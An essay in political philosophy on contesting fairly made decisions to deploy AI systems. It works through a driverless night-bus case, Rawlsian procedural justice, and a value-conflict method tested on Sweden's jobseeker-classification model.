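# Contesting fairly reached decisions on AI deployment

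## What it means to contest a fairly made deployment decision

Governments, companies and public agencies regularly decide whether an AI system may operate, for example whether police may scan faces in a street, whether a hospital may let software rank its patients, or whether a vehicle may drive itself. People object to some of these decisions even when the process was careful and open. To contest a fairly made decision is to maintain that it is unsafe, unjust or otherwise wrong while granting that the people who made it went about it properly. Political philosophers have long asked how much force such an objection keeps and what it entitles the objector to do, and disputes over AI have made these questions practical again.

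A decision of this sort is a deployment rule. It settles whether, where or on what conditions people may use an AI system.

### The night buses

Suppose a city council wants to run buses through the night without drivers. Its officials publish the evidence, including the test records and an estimate of three serious injuries a year. The council holds open hearings, gives its reasons in writing and provides a right of appeal. It then votes 9 to 2 to let the buses run with no staff on board, provided that expected serious injuries stay below four a year.

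An engineer who has reviewed the test records thinks that estimate is too low. She argues that the test buses drove mostly in dry weather and that a realistic figure for a full year is closer to six. She does not dispute the limit of four.

A dispatcher at the depot, whose job is to release each vehicle at the start of its run, refuses to send the buses out. He believes it is wrong to put people on a night bus with nobody aboard who could help if one of them fell ill, and a lower injury estimate would not change his mind.

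The last objector is a passenger who uses a wheelchair. Drivers used to lower the ramp for her and strap down her chair. With no staff on board, she cannot travel alone at night, and she says the rule denies her equal access to a service her taxes help pay for.

All of them had their say at the hearings, heard the council's answers and lost. They grant that the procedure was fair.

### How the council decided and what it decided

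A procedure is fair, in the sense used here, if it gives the people affected a proper say, public reasons for the decision and a way to appeal. A council can follow a fair procedure and still make a badly wrong decision.

An objection is procedural if it concerns how the decision-maker reached a decision, and substantive if it concerns the decision itself, whatever the procedure. The European Commission's expert group on AI drew a similar distinction in its ethics guidelines, quoted in *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020). The group wrote that fairness has "both a substantive and a procedural dimension", and that the procedural dimension includes the ability to contest decisions and seek redress. The engineer, the dispatcher and the passenger all object on substantive grounds.

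If the council had held its hearings in a hall with steps and no ramp, so that the passenger could not get in, she would also have a procedural objection. That objection could be sound even if the rule were excellent. The natural remedy would be to hold the hearings again, but the new hearings might end in the same 9 to 2 vote. She would then have no procedural complaint left and would still have the same trouble with the ramp. Most importantly, if the procedure was unfair, the question of what force an objection keeps after a fair procedure does not arise.

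*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for AI systems. In several of them, people's objections included the exclusion of affected communities from the decision. In a dispute over a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, the company required non-disclosure agreements that kept elected representatives from sharing details of the project with residents. A resident who supported data centres could still object to this secrecy.

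People also turn substantive complaints into procedural ones because the procedural version works better. Idaho used a formula to set the care budgets of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Those whose budgets fell wanted to attack the formula itself, but the state claimed that it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and on that ground they won a court-ordered replacement of the formula in 2017. Pi and colleagues report that fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully carried out the replacement. They advise people who contest AI systems to frame challenges around procedural rights rather than as technical disputes alone. That seems like sound advice for litigants, but such reframing means that the procedural complaints on record probably overstate how often procedure was people's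 main concern.

The two grounds are sometimes hard to tell apart. If the councillors never opened the engineer's submission, she did not get a proper say, and her objection is procedural. If they read it, answered it in writing and preferred the official figure, she is disagreeing with their judgment about buses in the rain. Reaching a conclusion she thinks absurd does not show that the council failed to listen, although people who lose are often tempted to infer that it does.

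All three objectors could be dismissed at once if a fair procedure left nothing to object to. The American political philosopher John Rawls thought this was true in one special class of cases, but applying it here would require an argument that deployment rules belong to that class.

### One bad night and the rule for every night

Most writing on "contestable AI" is about contesting a system's output, meaning what it did in one person's case, which is narrower than contesting the council's vote. Suppose the buses are running, and one drives past the passenger's stop because its cameras did not pick her out as someone waiting. If she complains to the operator, she is contesting an output, and she wins if she can show that the bus should have stopped. But even if every bus stopped for her, her original objection would remain, because there would still be nobody on board to strap down her chair.

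In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) reserve "contestability" for information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an institution revoke a decision about her. They treat whether anyone should use the model as a separate question of "justification", which concerns everyone the model might be used to judge. A person who contests an output bears the burden of proof and has to find the error herself, often against an institution that would rather she did not, whereas developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable enough to use. The two questions also need different evidence, because a model's overall track record bears on its use for everyone and not on whether it was right in a particular case, which depends on the details of that case.

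Neither kind of complaint implies the other. Huang and Grote point out that a hiring model may perform equally well across racial groups and still have rejected one applicant whom it would have accepted had he been white. A model may also harm a group unjustly without harming each of its members.

The law has mostly followed the narrower idea. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions about them, and Lyons and colleagues note that the right covers decisions made by solely automated means. In the United States, most proposals had concentrated on regulating whole systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argued for also giving individuals a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. The typical example in the technical literature is a rejected loan applicant. In *Explainable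 AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the applicant would have repaid the loan and needs evidence that would overturn the rejection.

A right of this kind would not help the engineer or the dispatcher, because no bus has made a decision about either of them. It would help the passenger only on the night when the bus drove past.

Some definitions reach further. Under an Australian ethics principle that Lyons and colleagues reproduce, people should have a timely process for challenging the "use or output" of a system, and "use" covers the council's vote. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) distinguish appeals after the event from "contestability by design", which opens up the choices made while a system is being developed and deployed. They also want institutions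 to explain why they deployed the system at all. In practice, people do not respect the boundary. Pi and colleagues found that disputes typically began with a concrete harm, such as one unfair decision, and spread to the design of the system and the organisation behind it. In disputes over exam grading, public surveillance and military applications, challengers argued that the use was inappropriate however well the technology performed. Unions, professional bodies and employees also contested deployments that had done them no immediate harm, which is roughly the dispatcher's position.

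The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) involved both a wrong output and a disputed rule. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The court accepted that the match was a mistake. But Thompson's claim, brought with Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on where, why and against whom it may use the system. The version they challenged dated from September 2024, more than six months after the stop.

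The court dismissed the claim in April 2026. The claimants had argued that the policy left officers too much discretion, not that it was disproportionate or that facial recognition was unlawful in principle. The judges held that the policy's criteria and safeguards were clear enough, and stressed that the merits of the technology as a policing tool were not their concern. A lawful policy can therefore still be a bad one, and a man can still be wrongly stopped under it. The ruling may not settle even the question of lawfulness. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

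### Is it wrong, does it bind, and what may the objector do?

Arguments about a rule like the council's tend to mix three questions: whether the decision is wrong, whether it binds people, and what an objector may do about it. Answering one leaves much about the others unsettled.

Whether the decision is wrong depends on both factual and moral questions. The engineer's objection is factual. If six people a year will be seriously injured, the service fails the council's own condition, and a few years of accident records would do much to show who was right. Those records would not settle the moral questions of what the city owes a passenger in a wheelchair and whether it is wrong to leave people alone on a bus at night.

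A decision binds when people have a reason to comply with it because of who made it or how, rather than what it says. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of a litter constable who tells you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. If the constable has genuine authority, the instruction itself gives you some reason to pick it up, though other reasons may outweigh it.

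The underlying issue is legitimacy, a decision-maker's right to decide for others. Good judgement alone does not give someone this right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, imagine someone who would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does, with care and by sound methods, but who still has no right to take it over. Public confidence does not establish the right either, since people can be mistaken about who is entitled to what. People have long disputed whether it comes from consent, public justification or a democratic vote.

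Authors use the word "legitimacy" in different ways, which easily causes misunderstanding. Lazar uses it for how people exercise power, and calls the right to exercise power "authority". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, use it to ask whether anyone should deploy an automated system in a given setting at all. That is close to asking whether the deployment rule is wrong, which is a separate question from whether the council had the right to make it.

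An objector can lodge an appeal, decline to take part, or go as far as blocking the depot gates. These actions need very different amounts of justification. An appeal needs hardly any, because the council provided for it.

The bus case shows that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the engineer is right about the six injuries, the decision is wrong, but it may still be binding if the councillors were entitled to judge the evidence and honestly misjudged it. The engineer may appeal, publish her figures and press for a new vote, but it does not follow that she may slip into the depot and disable the buses.

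Suppose the dispatcher is mistaken about unstaffed buses at night, and the decision to run them is right and binds the city. His employer might still do well to move him to the day shift, because it is a serious thing to make someone do what he sincerely believes is wrong. If he is right, that may excuse him from releasing the buses himself without entitling him to stop a colleague who is willing to do it.

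The passenger's case could lead to yet another conclusion. If no majority may vote away equal access, the rule is wrong and, at least for her, not binding, however good the hearings were. She would still have to decide whether to challenge it in court or block a bus in protest.

A decision can also be right without being binding. Suppose part of the route runs along a motorway that belongs to a national roads agency. Even if the council's conditions for that stretch were the best anyone could write, the council would have had no right to set them, just as the shrewd investor had no right to the friend's savings.

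People may nevertheless have good reason to do what someone without that right tells them. Stone and Mittelstadt mention apartheid South Africa, where the regime was illegitimate but preventing murder still justified enforcing the laws against it. Similarly, if a junior clerk with no authority over the bus service orders the depot to hold the night buses because the river has flooded an underpass, the dispatcher should hold them. His reason is the flood, and he would have the same reason if he had heard about it on the radio.

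## Pure procedural justice and whether deployment decisions fit it

If a fair procedure left no grounds for objection, the council could simply tell the engineer, the dispatcher and the passenger that they had their hearing and lost. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what sort of decision the bus rule is. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sorts procedures by whether the right outcome can be defined independently of the procedure and, if it can, whether the procedure is certain to produce it.

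### The cake, the trial and the card game

Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with several people sharing a cake, where a fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the others will take any larger slices first, he gets the most by cutting equally. The procedure is perfect because everyone knows what a fair division is before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to produce it, provided the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls thought such cases rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

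Rawls uses a criminal trial as his example of imperfect procedural justice. A court should convict a defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this. The court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls this an injustice even though it "springs from no human fault", so the prisoner has a complaint without having to find a flaw in the trial.

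Gambling illustrates pure procedural justice. Four friends gamble with £100 each. Rawls's conditions are that every bet has an expected gain of zero, that everyone bets voluntarily and that nobody cheats. (A £10 bet on a coin toss at even odds meets the first condition, because the chance of winning £10 equals the chance of losing it.) By midnight one player may have all £400, or each may still have £100. Nobody could have said beforehand which division was the right one. Whichever division the bets produce is fair or, as Rawls adds, "at least not unfair".

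Pure procedural justice therefore requires that there be no independent standard for the right result and that people actually carry out the procedure. Suppose one player pockets the other £300 while his friends are in the kitchen. He could have ended a fair game with the same £400, but that does not make the money his. The gamblers' result is fair only because of the bets that led to it, whereas anyone can check that slices of cake are equal without knowing who cut them. Similarly, a council that relied on pure procedural justice could not justify skipping its hearings by saying that they would have ended in a 9 to 2 vote anyway.

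### How the council might dismiss all three objectors

Someone who wanted to use this idea against every substantive objection to the bus rule could argue as follows:

1. No independent standard exists for deployment rules.
2. The council's procedure was fair.
3. The council actually followed it.
4. Where no independent standard exists and people have followed a fair procedure, the outcome is just, whatever it is.
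5. So the bus rule is just, and only procedural objections to it remain.

The argument is attractive because people who disagree about risk or disability can often still agree on how to vote, and because the council would not have to tell the losers that they are mistaken. Premise 4 is Rawls's account of pure procedural justice. The objectors have granted that the procedure was fair and that the council followed it, so the only premise left to dispute seems to be that no independent standard exists.

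They agreed only that the council gave them a proper say, public reasons and a route of appeal, which is less than the argument needs. Rawls's gamblers must enter the game freely and under fair conditions. When he applies the idea to income and wealth, he holds that the required procedure exists only against a background of a just constitution and just economic and social institutions. If the city had spent decades building stations without lifts, one careful round of hearings about buses would not make the resulting transport system just.

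Rawls also distinguished lawmaking from gambling. He applied pure procedural justice to the distribution of income and wealth that results when people live within just institutions. He thought it would be a mistake to check each transaction separately or to track everyone's changing position. But he wrote that the political process is "at best one of imperfect procedural justice", because any constitution can produce unjust laws, and his principles of justice provide a standard for recognising them. A council vote on buses is much more like lawmaking than like a series of bets, so anyone who claims that it has no independent standard cannot cite Rawls in support.

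The usual defence appeals to disagreement, but disagreement does not show that there is no standard for judging which side was right. The city could still be divided after the hearings because the standard is hard to apply, or because people dispute which standard is correct. Jurors also disagree about whether a defendant is guilty, even though he either committed the offence or did not.

### Taking the bus rule apart

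The bus rule combines several decisions, and they differ in whether anything besides the vote could make them right.

The council's vote does not settle whether serious injuries will stay below its limit of four a year. If the engineer's estimate of six is right, a unanimous vote would not have made it wrong. People can argue at length about such estimates, and in this respect this part of the rule resembles a trial, where guilt is disputed but does not depend on the verdict.

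The council chose the limit itself, but Newey (2012), in *Just Politics*, explains why this does not matter very much. As Ceva and Rossi (2013) summarise him in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Diversity*, even a political procedure that defines what a word such as "justice" covers has no further authority over that once it has fixed the word's reference. The council may be entitled to decide that "safe enough" means fewer than four serious injuries a year, but it cannot then decide by vote that six injuries meet that limit.

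Whether four was the right limit is a separate question. It is hard to believe that any moral standard favours four over three or five, although a limit of 400 would be indefensible and a limit of zero would take every bus out of service, including those with human drivers.

Now suppose that running without drivers saves the city £2 million a year, which the council can spend either on cutting night fares or on running the buses until four in the morning instead of two. Cleaners who finish work at three want later buses, and students who go home at one want cheaper ones. The council votes for longer hours. This choice is the part of the rule most like gambling, because the students would struggle to give a reason why cheaper fares were the right answer regardless of the vote.

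Even so, it is controversial to say that only the vote could settle the matter, because that rejects both the utilitarian view and Rawls's own. Rawls points out that utilitarians have, at least in principle, an independent standard for every distribution, which is whether it produces the greatest net balance of satisfaction. On their view, one of the two options is better unless they tie, and the council may have picked the worse one. Rawls would have asked which policy did more for the worst-off, though he admits that a precise answer normally requires more information than we can expect to have.

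The passenger's claim to equal access is harder to classify. She can state it without mentioning a vote, so if justice requires equal access, this part of the rule can be judged by a standard independent of the procedure, and it fails. One councillor might reply that "equal access" is too vague to settle anything until somebody decides what it involves, such as whether a van with an attendant would be enough if she had to book it an hour ahead. Another might say that she already received equal treatment at the hearing, where her voice counted as much as anyone's.

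Rawls is of limited use here. He thought that violations of the equal basic liberties, such as liberty of conscience and the right to vote, were often obvious, and that people could reasonably disagree about most social and economic policies. A ramp on a night bus does not fit easily into either category. He also assumed that everyone has physical needs "within the normal range" to postpone the hard cases, so he was not trying to answer the passenger's question.

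"Equal access" is vague, but it still rules some things out. Reasonable people may disagree about the van, but it is much harder to find a reading of equal access that allows the city to offer her no way to travel alone at night.

The injury condition alone refutes premise 1 as a general claim about deployment rules. A defender could restrict the premise to matters such as how the city spends its savings, where it may well be true, but none of the three objectors was complaining about that. The dispatcher may be wrong about unstaffed buses at night, but most people would say that the council's vote did not make him wrong.

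### A vote within limits

Rawls had a further category, quasi-pure procedural justice, that suits the bus rule better. His principles of justice often allow several laws or policies. He says these are all equally just, and that we then have to fall back on quasi-pure procedural justice. Under it, a law or policy is just if it lies within the range that the principles allow and the legislature has in fact enacted it in ways that a just constitution authorises.

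On this view, the council could justly have spent its savings on fares or on hours, and it voted for hours. The students no longer have a complaint of injustice, although they can campaign for a different decision next year. An official who preferred cheaper fares could not have introduced them on her own authority, even though they would have been just if the council had voted for them. Similarly, a limit of four may be just because the council chose it from several acceptable limits.

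On the quasi-pure account, the engineer's and the passenger's objections still stand. If the service will injure six people a year, or if justice does not permit a night service that excludes people in wheelchairs, the rule is outside the permitted range, whatever the vote. The advantage of this account is that it lets us judge each part of a rule separately. A deployment rule usually raises some questions that have an independent standard, as a criminal trial does, and some that do not, as in gambling.

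The quasi-pure account leaves open where the range ends, and the council cannot settle that by declaring its own rule acceptable. If it could, every rule it passed would be just, and the limits would exclude nothing. A court or regulator might rule on the question, but either can make mistakes, so its ruling would be a matter of imperfect procedural justice. Objectors can therefore learn from the quasi-pure account what they need to show, but not whether they have shown it.

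Rawls's explanation of the range also has a weakness. He says that it is "not always clear" which of several arrangements people would choose from the standpoint his theory prescribes, and that when it is unclear, justice is to that extent indeterminate. But one option can be right even when it is unclear which one. Reasonable experts might put the injury figure anywhere between three and six. The council would be seriously wrong to infer that any figure in that range is as good as any other, because the number of people the buses injure does not depend on the estimates. The council has a free choice only when several outcomes are acceptable, not merely when several estimates are reasonable.

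### Can people agree on procedures and nothing else?

A defender of the original argument might make the more modest claim that, even if independent standards of justice exist, people with different religions and moral outlooks will never agree on them but can agree on fair procedures. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire held a view of this kind. He thought that a person could reasonably insist on being heard, but that insisting on winning, as a general matter, was fanatical. If he was right, the council's best reply to the passenger is that a fair procedure is all that she and her neighbours could ever have agreed on.

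Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), argues that agreement on a procedure already depends on some agreement about substance. He imagines a society of several religions in which everyone accepts democratic procedures and has full political rights, but people do not agree on religious liberty. The majority passes a constitutional amendment requiring everyone to worship on Sundays. Opponents can still vote, speak and campaign for repeal, but some of them believe that God has commanded them to worship on another day. Cohen asks how they could ever have consented to a process that might realistically produce such a law. People will more readily agree to settle disputes by voting if some things are not open to a vote.

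Hampshire's defenders could reply that the society just needs a better procedure, such as one requiring a very large majority for any law on religion. Cohen responds that if we call that procedure fairer because it better protects religious practice, we are judging it by its results and relying on a view about the importance of religious practice that the procedure did not supply. *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) presents a similar dilemma for procedures based on an imagined social contract, as in Hobbes and Rawls. Such procedures are either purely procedural but not just, or just but only derivatively procedural.

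Cohen also argues that democratic procedures limit the reasons people may give within them. Everyone is allowed to take part partly because citizens are equals, and someone who accepts this cannot argue in the council chamber that certain people's interests count for less. If the council had published as its reason that few wheelchair users go out at night and that their evenings matter less than other people's, the passenger could have objected to the substance of that reason by appealing to the same idea of equality that entitled her to a hearing. It is reasonable to demand a say partly because people have an interest in being publicly recognized as equals, and Cohen thinks the same interest supports fair opportunities and a fair distribution of resources.

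He concludes only that if moral disagreement does not prevent people from agreeing on fair procedures, it does not prevent them from agreeing on substantive justice either. A thoroughgoing sceptic could accept this and say that agreement on either is hopeless. But the council cannot say this, because it relies on the fairness of its own procedure.

How much this helps the passenger is less clear. Getting home at night matters a great deal to her, but a city could decide very little by voting if it exempted everything that matters this much to somebody. The Sunday law forces believers to violate what they regard as a duty to God, which is an unusually strong reason not to put a subject to a vote. Cohen gives reasons to think that some outcomes should be ruled out, but showing that a night bus without a ramp operator is one of them would take a further argument. He also grants that people often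 tolerate even a deeply objectionable result after a fair chance to make their case, and that a fair procedure can sometimes justify an outcome. He denies only that this makes procedural values the only fundamental ones.

### Justice in how people treat one another

Fair procedures may matter for reasons other than their tendency to produce good results. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021), in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, contrast two explanations of why a defendant should have a hearing. On the instrumental view, which they attribute to Rawls in his discussion of trials, a hearing is valuable because it helps the court reach the right verdict. Philosophers such as Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron hold that a court that refused to hear a defendant would treat him unjustly even if it were certain of his guilt, because it would fail to respect him as someone who can reason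 and explain himself.

The political theorist Emanuela Ceva defends the idea that procedures can be just in their own right. Her defence rests on three questions, which she and Rossi set out in their joint introduction: who is entitled to exercise coercive power, on what terms people who cooperate should deal with one another, and how they should distribute the benefits and burdens of cooperating. Ceva takes the first question to concern legitimacy and the other two to concern justice. She grants that it is debatable whether procedures can settle how to distribute benefits and burdens. But she argues that they are well suited to the question of how people should deal with one another, because some ways of treating people in a dispute are morally acceptable in themselves, whatever the outcome.

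Ceva had applied this thought to political conflicts over values in an earlier paper, *Value Conflicts, Adversary Argumentation and Procedural Equality* (2010). Hampshire believed each side in such a conflict should have a hearing. Ceva agreed but thought he had not given the principle a convincing foundation, and she proposed to derive it from the idea that all parties should have an equal chance to have a say.

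If Ceva is right, the hearings had value whether or not the council reached the right decision. But the argument against the objectors still fails, because the passenger can accept that the council treated her justly when it listened to her and still say that it treated her unjustly when it approved a service she cannot use. Her complaint about the service is about how benefits and burdens are distributed, which is where Ceva makes the weakest claims for procedure.

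It is also unclear who should get an equal hearing. Valentini, discussing Ceva's book *Interactive Justice*, argues that Ceva pays too little attention to who counts as a party to a conflict, and that a closer look may cast doubt on the equal right to a hearing. The passenger, for example, depends on the night buses, while another resident may never have taken one and may object only to driverless vehicles in general. It is not obvious that both should have equal say, or that commuters from the next town should have none.

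The council could put that question to a vote too, but it would first have to decide who may vote on it. Most theorists think that democratic procedures cannot give democratic legitimacy to decisions about those procedures themselves. Beckman (2017), in *Deciding the Demos*, argues that they can under well-defined circumstances, and gives the example of referendums on extending the vote to excluded groups. Even if he is right, the claim that the council's procedure was fair still depends on a view about whose interests were at stake in the buses.

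### A fair bet that ruins a family

Even if the bus rule were a case of pure procedural justice, the last step of the argument would still fail, because an outcome can be both just and bad.

If one of the four gamblers loses the month's rent in a fair bet, made freely and without cheating, the winner has done him no injustice and owes him nothing. But the loser's children may lose their home. His wife can tell him that he was reckless, and the winner might return some of the money out of kindness, without either of them believing that the result was unfair.

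The council's decision to spend its savings on longer hours can be criticised in the same way. If the buses run almost empty after two, the council is wasting £2 million a year. If they wake everyone along the route, the city has become a worse place to live. A resident who complains about the waste or the noise is objecting to the decision itself, however well the council ran the hearings. She can still agree that the council has treated nobody unjustly.

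## Using fair procedures to settle value conflicts about AI

A vote can settle a choice between acceptable options, such as lower night fares and longer hours. To rely on this, a public body needs a way to identify the acceptable options and a fair way to choose among them. In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, the philosopher de Fine Licht (2025) proposes a method for both.

De Fine Licht starts from the fact that the usual criteria for trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, transparency and fairness, often conflict, so a public agency cannot fully satisfy them all. Some of these criteria are derivative, meaning they matter because they serve deeper values. For example, an official may want a model she can explain because the law requires her to give reasons. Other values are fundamental, including legality and democracy for a public agency. When derivative values conflict,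 the agency can look to the values behind them and discard the options that serve those values worse. When fundamental values conflict, it may have nothing further to appeal to, and de Fine Licht then turns to pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes its own outcome just.

His method has eight steps. The agency defines the values at stake and works out what kind of conflict it faces. It discards clearly inferior systems and looks for technical changes that would ease the conflict. If a fundamental conflict remains, the people affected deliberate and vote. The agency then provides for appeals and outside oversight.

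### Discarding the clearly inferior options

Suppose the council needs cameras that help its night buses detect people waiting at stops. It cares about how many people a system detects and how long the system keeps its recordings.

| System | Waiting passengers detected | Recordings kept for |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | a day |
| B | 95% | a week |
| C | 99% | a month |

The dominance principle eliminates an option if another is better in at least one respect and no worse in any. System A detects more people than B and keeps its recordings for less time, so B is eliminated. A and C remain because C detects more people than A, but A keeps its recordings for less time.

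Supervaluationism, which comes from the philosophy of vague language, helps when a criterion is vague. "Privacy" might mean short storage, few staff with access or blurred faces. One system is definitely worse for privacy than another if it is worse on every reasonable precise meaning of the word. If a fourth system stored recordings for longer than A, showed them to more staff and captured faces more sharply, the council could call it worse for privacy than A without choosing among those meanings. If it stored recordings for longer but let fewer people watch them, whether it was worse would depend on the meaning chosen.

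The council can use the economist Amartya Sen's idea of maximality when it cannot rank all the options. An option is maximal if no other option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. There may be no optimal option here, but A and C are both maximal, so the council can rationally choose either. B is not maximal because A is better than B, even if nobody can rank B against C.

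Maximality relies on judgments about which options are worse overall but does not supply them. De Fine Licht illustrates maximality with an agency that excludes one system because another is consistently easier to explain. That reason is not sufficient, since the excluded system might have been more accurate.

The council could toss a coin between A and C, but de Fine Licht gives two reasons against it. He agrees with the philosophers Anders Herlitz and Sadek that a high-stakes decision needs a justification the people affected could accept, which a coin toss does not provide. He also cites Chrisoula Andreou, who points out that a series of arbitrary choices can turn out badly. If one coin toss moves the council from A to C this year and another moves it from C to B next year, it ends up with a system worse than A in both respects.

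### Six conditions for a fair decision

Two options are incommensurable, on the definition de Fine Licht uses, if it is not determinately true that either is better or that they are equally good. Following Herlitz and Sadek, he wants people to deliberate about such options first and vote afterwards. He adds six conditions:

- Publicity means that the agency publishes its decisions and its reasons for them.
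- Relevance limits those reasons to evidence and principles that all parties have reason to accept. A supplier could not argue from its own profits alone.
- Inclusion brings in everyone the decision affects. For a public service, this means the people who use it, pay for it and work in it, and the agency has to seek out groups that officials usually overlook.
- Fair cooperation asks participants to respect one another and look for common ground. The agency also has to teach people enough about AI to take part.
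- Appeal and revision allow people to challenge the decision and reopen it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement gives some body the job of checking that the agency meets the other five conditions.

De Fine Licht chose these conditions because theories of procedural justice and institutional practice largely agree on them. This agreement makes the conditions practical, but it does not show that together they are enough to make an outcome just.

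### Accountability for reasonableness

Four of the six conditions were already familiar from debates about health care. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked when a health service or insurer may refuse to pay for treatment that would help a patient. People disagree about how much priority the sickest should have, and about when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few. Daniels and Sabin did not expect people to agree on principles precise enough to settle such cases, so they proposed a fair process called "accountability for reasonableness".

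Their publicity condition requires the decision-maker to make its decisions and the reasons for them public. The relevance condition requires those reasons to appeal to evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited money. The third condition requires a way to challenge and revise decisions, and the fourth requires some form of regulation, voluntary or public, to ensure that the decision-maker meets the other three. De Fine Licht adds inclusion and fair cooperation, drawing on theorists of democracy and equality.

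The main criticism of this approach is that people can deliberate fairly and still not answer the substantive question. Suppose a committee can fund only one of two programmes. A drug would give ten people another ten years of life each, or 100 years in total. A screening programme would give a thousand people two months each, or about 167 years in total. The members all agree that the size of each person's benefit and the total benefit both matter. The committee can publish its reasons and hear appeals without learning which consideration should prevail, and two equally careful committees could reach opposite decisions. Telling a member that the right answer is whatever the committee decides doesn't help her work out how she ought to vote.

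Defenders of the approach can reply that it was meant for exactly these disagreements, and that a committee with a public record of its reasons at least has to treat similar cases consistently. That is a benefit, but it doesn't settle how the member should vote. De Fine Licht's elimination tests help a little more, because they rule out some wrong answers before the vote.

### The Swedish jobseekers

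De Fine Licht tests his method on a system that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to decide who may join a support programme called Prepare and Match. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) had already studied the system in detail in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*. The agency trained a neural network on 1.1 million profiles of past jobseekers to estimate a person's chance of finding work within six months. The system combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed, then either recommends the programme or classes the person as too close to the job market to need it or too far from it to benefit without other help. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but the agency tells them to follow the recommendation in most cases. To override a negative recommendation, they must contact a special working group.

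Even experts find it hard to follow how a neural network reaches a result, so the agency used LIME, which approximates the network's behaviour in a single case with a simpler model. LIME can produce different explanations for the same prediction. In its explanations, the agency always listed the length of unemployment first, whether or not it mattered most in that person's case. Berman and colleagues doubt that these explanations satisfy Swedish administrative law, which requires a clear statement of reasons.

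The network classified 68% of jobseekers correctly, against a random baseline of 57%. A linear model classified 66% correctly, but it is easier to explain because it adds up the effects of separate factors. De Fine Licht thinks the two percentage points could matter a great deal, since the agency makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. At 200,000 decisions, the difference would be 4,000 people.

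He finds that the network does better on every reading of "accuracy" and the linear model on every reading of "legal justification". He then suggests, while admitting that the matter is not clear-cut, that the network may fail the maximality test after all because two points of accuracy do not make up for its disadvantages in legality and democracy. This seems to be a mistake, because judging that two points are too few means making the trade-off he had reserved for deliberation. If accuracy and ease of justification are incommensurable here, both models pass the test and a committee has to choose between them. Someone who lost the vote could still think the committee had chosen badly, but would find it hard to show that any committee had to choose otherwise. The exception is if the network's explanations are unlawful, in which case the committee should not have had the network as an option.

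### Is 74% better than 68%?

The agency also tested a decision tree combined with six linear models. This combined model was easier to interpret than the network and 74% accurate. If we take the figures at face value, it was also more accurate than the network, so the dominance principle rules out the network. If a committee held perfectly fair hearings and still voted for the network, it would have picked the worse system, and a jobseeker could object to that choice without faulting the hearings.

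De Fine Licht never applies the dominance test to the combined model. He introduces it later as a possible technical improvement and says there could still be compelling reasons to choose the network. The reasons he offers are that neural networks have outperformed linear models elsewhere, that the government has told agencies to adopt AI, and that it is questionable whether linear models and simple decision trees count as AI at all. These reasons are weak. The success of other networks is a reason to try to build a better network, but not to use this one. A jobseeker whom the agency wrongly turns away gains nothing from the software counting as AI. If the government's directive required the worse model, that would be an objection to the directive. De Fine Licht later says that his method might have favoured the combined model, but he leaves the outcome to deliberation.

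However, the figures may not be comparable. Berman and colleagues compare them and suggest that a simpler model could do as well as the network or better. The 68% measures how well the system identified who would need support, judged by whether they had work after six months. The other two models predict how long a person will be unemployed, and their figures come from separate agency reports.

The network's figure also reflects a volume goal that constrained how many people the system could recommend for support. The comparison does not show that the combined model worked under the same constraint, and this could make a large difference. Berman and colleagues calculate that treating every jobseeker as needing support would have been right 82% of the time, because most registered jobseekers do not find work within six months.

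That rule is also very easy to explain, so it would dominate all three models if only accuracy and explainability mattered. But supporting everyone costs too much. The dominance test therefore works only if the agency counts every value that matters, including cost, and measures each option the same way.

So the objector cannot yet say that the network is worse, but she has an objection that a fair vote would not answer. She can say that the agency had good reason to suspect that a better system was available, and that it should test both on the same people, for the same outcome and within the same budget.

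### Leaving the decision to caseworkers

Another option is to use no model. In the earlier study, caseworkers identified about 10% of the people who went on to be unemployed for a long time, while a simple linear model identified about 60%. But the caseworkers wrongly flagged only about 3% of the others, compared with the model's 15%. De Fine Licht writes that both the network and the linear model did far better than caseworkers, but he misreports the 10% as their accuracy in predicting long-term unemployment.

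Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 jobseekers will be unemployed for a long time. The caseworkers would correctly flag 2 of them and correctly leave about 78 of the other 80 unflagged. The model would correctly flag 12 and leave 68 unflagged, so each would be right about roughly 80 people in 100. The model would find many more of those who need help, which may well be more important, but it would not be several times as accurate. Berman and colleagues conclude that the evidence does little to show whether the model outperforms caseworkers.

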